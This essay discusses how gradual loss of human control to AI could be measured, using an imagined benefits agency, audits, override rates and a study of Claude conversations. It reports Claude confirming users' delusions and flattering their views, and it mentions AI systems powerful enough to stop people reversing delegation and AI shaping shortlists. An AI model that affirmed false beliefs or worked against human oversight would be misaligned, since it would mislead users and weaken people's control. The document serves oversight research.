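After step 4, the government could still go back to deciding every claim by hand. That would take 600,000 hours a year, or 400 caseworkers working 1,500 hours each. The 40 who remain could decide 20,000 claims a year, so if it took a year to hire and train the other 360, about 180,000 claims would pile up. That would be painful, but the remaining caseworkers could train the new ones, and people could still apply the rules.

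After step 5, people could no longer reverse the arrangement in practice. A minister could order a return to human decisions, but the agency would have nobody who knew how to make them and no rules that a person could apply. The government would have to write new rules and rebuild the agency from scratch while claimants needed money for next month's rent. It would almost certainly leave the AI running, even if it disliked the decisions. The sixth step would make reversal even harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same problem for whole economies, where AI becomes harder to switch off as people's livelihoods come to depend on it.

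In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to undo large-scale delegation to AI. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. The agency loses control for the first reason alone. It could have avoided this by keeping the 40 caseworkers to handle a tenth of the claims, with rules they could apply, although those claimants would have waited longer.

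## How a slow loss of human control could be measured

For most of its decline, the imaginary benefits agency would have looked well run because it decided claims faster and received fewer appeals. To notice the problem in time, someone would have had to track other things, such as how many files caseworkers still read and whether they could manage without the software.

AI's effect on a whole society is much harder to measure. A drug trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, but no country has an identical copy without AI. Countries that adopt AI slowly are a poor substitute because they also differ in wealth, laws and politics. Comparing a country with its own past is unreliable too, because recessions, wars and elections change the country over the same period.

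People's standards can change too. In both 2026 and 2046, a yearly survey might find that 60% of people think they have enough say in official decisions about them. But the 2026 respondents might have in mind an official who can change a decision, and the 2046 respondents a comment box on a form. Researchers can partly correct for this by also asking each year how much say the same hypothetical person has, such as a woman whose claim a computer refuses and who can't reach a human. If later respondents think she has more say than earlier respondents did, standards have fallen.

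*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that forecasting from past trends, or studies that follow the same subjects for years, might reveal gradual disempowerment before its worst effects. But it says researchers still need a clear definition of what they are looking for.

### What Claude's conversations show

The first large study of this kind measured individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that:

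- the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements don't reflect their own values;
- their actions don't fit their values.

One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

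The definition of situational disempowerment leaves out political influence, so someone who understands the world and acts on her values doesn't meet it, even if her government ignores her. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS, doesn't count either, unless she needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so there is potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses that power.

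AI models classified the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. When a rating was at least moderate, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Other software grouped and summarised the cases so that researchers didn't have to read people's chats.

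| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Anthropic reported that mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development.

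Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often it agreed with what users already suspected, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed that relatives or intelligence services were watching them. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. The conversations are weak evidence of manipulation, since Claude wasn't obviously steering people towards its own aim, but people can give up their judgement without being manipulated.

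The rates are approximate. On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. About 1,100 conversations got a severe rating for distorting beliefs and about 6,100 got a moderate one. If Opus wrongly rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe ratings.

### Why potential and satisfaction can mislead

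Only about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that the user's beliefs had been distorted. In the rest, the user may have ignored Claude, or may have closed the chat, acted on a false belief and never mentioned it again. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. But a classifier could also inflate the figures by mistaking a joke or a story for a sincere belief. Interviewing users a few months later would help show which error is larger.

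The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain the whole increase. New Claude models came out at about the same time, but the rise took several months, which doesn't fit a sudden effect of their release.

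A change in who gives ratings could produce a similar rise. Say users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 20 are potentially disempowering. A better model cuts the complaints to 100, leaving 600 rated conversations. The same 20 now make up 3.3% of the ratings instead of 2%. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Their approval fell below average when there were signs that they had acted, or judged something, against their own values. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that watched only its ratings could therefore see satisfaction rise while its users adopted more false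 beliefs.

Developers also use people's preferences in training. The researchers tested whether this encourages disempowering answers, using 360 prompts designed to draw them out. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and selected the ones that scored highest on a *preference model*, software that predicts which answers people will prefer. This selection didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training on preferences may not cause such answers, but it probably won't prevent them either.

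### How many people a survey would need

Surveys have trouble detecting small changes in opinion. Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). Researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect, would need:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.034² ≈ 13,600

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rule. A difference counts only if it is at least 1.96 times the *standard error*, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the estimate. The 0.84 gives a real effect an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. The formula begins with 2 because chance affects the averages of both groups. Detecting effects half as large would require four times as many people.

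A study needs far fewer people if it surveys the same ones before and after. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* had 2,566 participants, and simply comparing their final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.040 SD. The actual standard error was 0.018 SD, presumably because the researchers adjusted for earlier answers. With the same gain in precision, a study would need about 5,600 people in total instead of 27,200.

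An ordinary national poll includes about 1,000 people, with a new sample each time. If support for a policy is near 50%, two such polls can easily differ by 4 points by chance alone. Detecting a fall of 1 point would take about 39,000 people in each poll.

Even a poll of the entire population couldn't show that manipulation caused the fall, because it would have no comparison group. A recession or a popular politician's speech could have caused the same fall. The poll might also miss the effect of a chatbot that argued against whatever each user believed, since shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

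### Labour's share of income

Other indicators measure institutions instead of opinions. One is the share of income that goes to workers, which matters because people have less bargaining power if the economy doesn't need their work. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers received 52.8% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An index of the same measure in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7% in the third quarter.

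AI can't have caused most of this decline. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*, and GDN Online mentions older causes such as globalisation and weaker unions. Haver Analytics, using a different definition, found that the share fell about 8 points between 2000 and 2022 and wrote that the further fall expected from AI investment "hasn't happened yet". Scheid (2026), however, attributes part of the recent decline to AI.

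National totals can't settle this disagreement. The warning would be stronger if labour's share fell fastest in the industries that had adopted AI most, and didn't recover when demand for workers rose. Governments should also track how much of their revenue comes from taxing work. A government that depends on taxing AI may have less reason to serve its citizens, as *Position* (2026) also argues.

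Labour's share of income could still be a misleading measure of human control. It might fall even though workers kept their political power and gained shares in companies. It might also stay level while AI took over the courts and ministries, because relatively few people work there.

### Human review and overturned advice

Counting decisions made without human review comes closer to measuring who is in charge. But a raw count would give a spam filter's decision the same weight as a prison sentence, and many automated decisions leave people better off. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on LessWrong, warns that measures of AI adoption often don't distinguish uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI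 write all their code may be getting more of what they want. The post suggests adding interviews with the people who use AI in each field.

A better measure would count only decisions with serious consequences, such as refusing a benefit or removing a child from a home. If more of these decisions became final even though nobody with the power to change them had read the file, that would be a warning. Counting officials' signatures wouldn't reveal this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever an algorithm recommends, so a count of parliamentary votes would look normal.

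RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) proposes tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI handles. A falling override rate can mean that the AI is making fewer mistakes or that people are catching fewer of them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 50 wrong. Officials catch 40 of the mistakes, so they overturn 4% of the recommendations. If they overturn only 0.8% a few years later, the AI could be making 10 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations, with officials catching 8, or it could still be making 50, with officials catching 8.

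| | AI's mistakes | Mistakes officials catch | Overturned | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 40 | 4% | 10 |
| Later, if the AI has improved | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Later, if officials have stopped checking | 50 | 8 | 0.8% | 42 |

Managers could tell the last two cases apart by planting 100 wrong recommendations and correcting them before they affected anyone. Careful officials would catch about 80, and careless ones about 16. Officials might be more careful if they knew they were being tested, so managers should plant the errors unannounced throughout the year. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that tests like this mainly find the failures people expect. They can miss an institution that spots a mistake but responds slowly, or not at all because it fears liability.

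### Switching the AI off

A *reversibility test* checks whether a service still works without AI. The benefits agency could choose a few offices at random each year, turn off the AI for a week, and record how many claims staff decided and how many they got wrong. If restoring a tolerable service took longer than claimants could wait for their money, that would be a warning.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise to do it. Everyday performance may not reveal the loss of this expertise. QOSHE's *Agency Decay and the Risk of AI's Asymptomatic Harms* (2026) argues that workers' judgement can weaken while their results improve, citing a year-long study of 42 radiation oncology specialists as an example. A hospital that doesn't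 test its staff's judgement might discover the decline only during an AI outage.

A problem found late could be much harder to fix. In a model by researchers at MIT, very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, which depletes the knowledge everyone shares. The model has a tipping point, so a society could seem to cope until its shared knowledge fell below a critical level. This result is theoretical, but it is a reason to repeat the tests every year.

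Staff who know the date of a test can prepare for it, and a week is too short to exhaust them or reveal every missing skill. Passing also shows only that people could run the service themselves. They might still lack the political power to switch the AI off. Failing doesn't always mean that people have lost control. Few payroll departments could go back to paper, but their employers still decide whom to pay.

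### Whether policy still follows opinion

If people still influence their government, their preferences should help predict what it does. Researchers could poll the public on 100 proposals each year and later check which became law. Policy has never followed opinion closely on every subject, so a useful warning would be a steady weakening of the link between the two compared with the years before AI.

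Manipulation could improve an indicator that tracks how often policy matches majority opinion. For example, policy might match majority opinion on 60 proposals at first and on 75 ten years later. The government may have become more responsive, or its chatbots may have persuaded people to want what ministers had already planned. Polling people before the government announces its plans would help distinguish these explanations. If those early answers stopped predicting policy while later answers matched it more closely than before, opinion might be following policy. Investigators would then need to examine what the chatbots had told people.

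### Attempts to build a general measure

Moon and Boudreaux say there is no widely accepted way to measure how AI erodes human decision-making. They propose counting *decisive coalitions*, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members are a decisive coalition. If AI systems take two of the seats, every decisive coalition still needs at least one human. Once they take a third seat, the AIs can decide without any humans, even though two humans still attend and vote.

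The measure shows that one small replacement can matter much more than the one before it. But formal seats are easier to count than influence. For example, an AI with no vote could prepare the shortlist and leave out the option that the members would have preferred. Moon and Boudreaux call this *agenda control*, and Boudreaux considers it the hardest mechanism to see. An auditor could look for it by having people draw up their own shortlists for a random sample of decisions without seeing the AI's.

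*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). It acknowledges that choosing which kinds of influence count is a value judgement, and that the number doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A country where one ruler commanded every AI system might score well. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues try to measure how much power different groups have to shape AI.

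Publishing the indicators separately would be more useful than combining them into a single score, which would be easy to report but could stay level while labour's share fell and some other part rose. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. These audits could complement the indicators, which mostly show changes after they have happened.

### A practical monitoring design

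Monitoring would work best if it started before the AI did. Suppose a government plans to introduce AI in 100 benefits offices.

1. For a year beforehand, researchers record error rates, appeals, reading times and claimants' views. They publish their measures and thresholds so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.
2. Offices adopt the AI in random order over four years, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Ten offices, also chosen at random, keep human decisions permanently.
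3. Researchers survey the same claimants every year, including people who have stopped claiming.
4. Independent auditors get the AI's recommendations, the officials' changes and the different wordings the AI has tried in its letters.
5. Results beyond a threshold trigger a response that the government agreed to in advance.

The permanent comparison group matters because slow effects may appear only after every other office has changed. It would also keep trained staff, but some claimants would wait longer.

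Assigning whole offices also requires more people than assigning individuals. If differences between offices account for just 1% of the variation in people's answers, surveying 272 people in each of the 100 offices (27,200 in total) provides about as much information as surveying 7,300 independently assigned people.

These thresholds are only illustrations, but they show how specific the agreement would need to be:

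| Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that officials catch | Below 70% | Give officials more time per file and test again |
| Appeals by refused claimants | A third lower than in comparison offices | Check the refusals and the wording of letters |
| Time to restore service without AI | More than two weeks | Stop expanding the AI and train more staff |

Some alarms would be false. Three measurements every three months make 12 checks a year, and if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a false one would occur about every 20 months. The first alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, and the programme should stop only if that look confirms the alarm.

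A chatbot company could keep a random 1% of its users on a version without a new feature, such as long-term memory, and compare their views and habits with other users'. On a service with 100 million users, the smaller group would have a million people, and if enough of them answered surveys, the company could measure effects well below 0.034 SD. But people in this group could switch to another chatbot, and, as in the experiments on leaving Facebook, the change would not affect most people around them. The comparison would therefore tend to understate the feature's effect.

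Auditors could use a method that summarises conversations without showing researchers anyone's chats, like the one Sharma and colleagues applied to Claude. They published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis. An independent body should choose the sample and run the classifier, because a company that controls both can leave out the conversations that make it look worst.

### Who would prefer to ignore the results

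AI companies would have a financial reason to play down harm from conversations that customers rate highly. Agency managers would have to explain why they cut the staff they now needed, and might face lawsuits over past mistakes. A minister who had promised savings would want to wait for more evidence, especially if retraining had to be paid for before an election. Competition between countries would add to the pressure to carry on.

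The public might not object either, because people like faster decisions and agreeable chatbots. The monitoring body would therefore need funding that the monitored organisations couldn't cut, and a duty to publish its results on a fixed date. The law could also require an agency that crossed a threshold to stop expanding its use of AI unless parliament voted to continue. Ministers could carry on, but they would have to defend the decision in public while there were still caseworkers who could take over from the AI.
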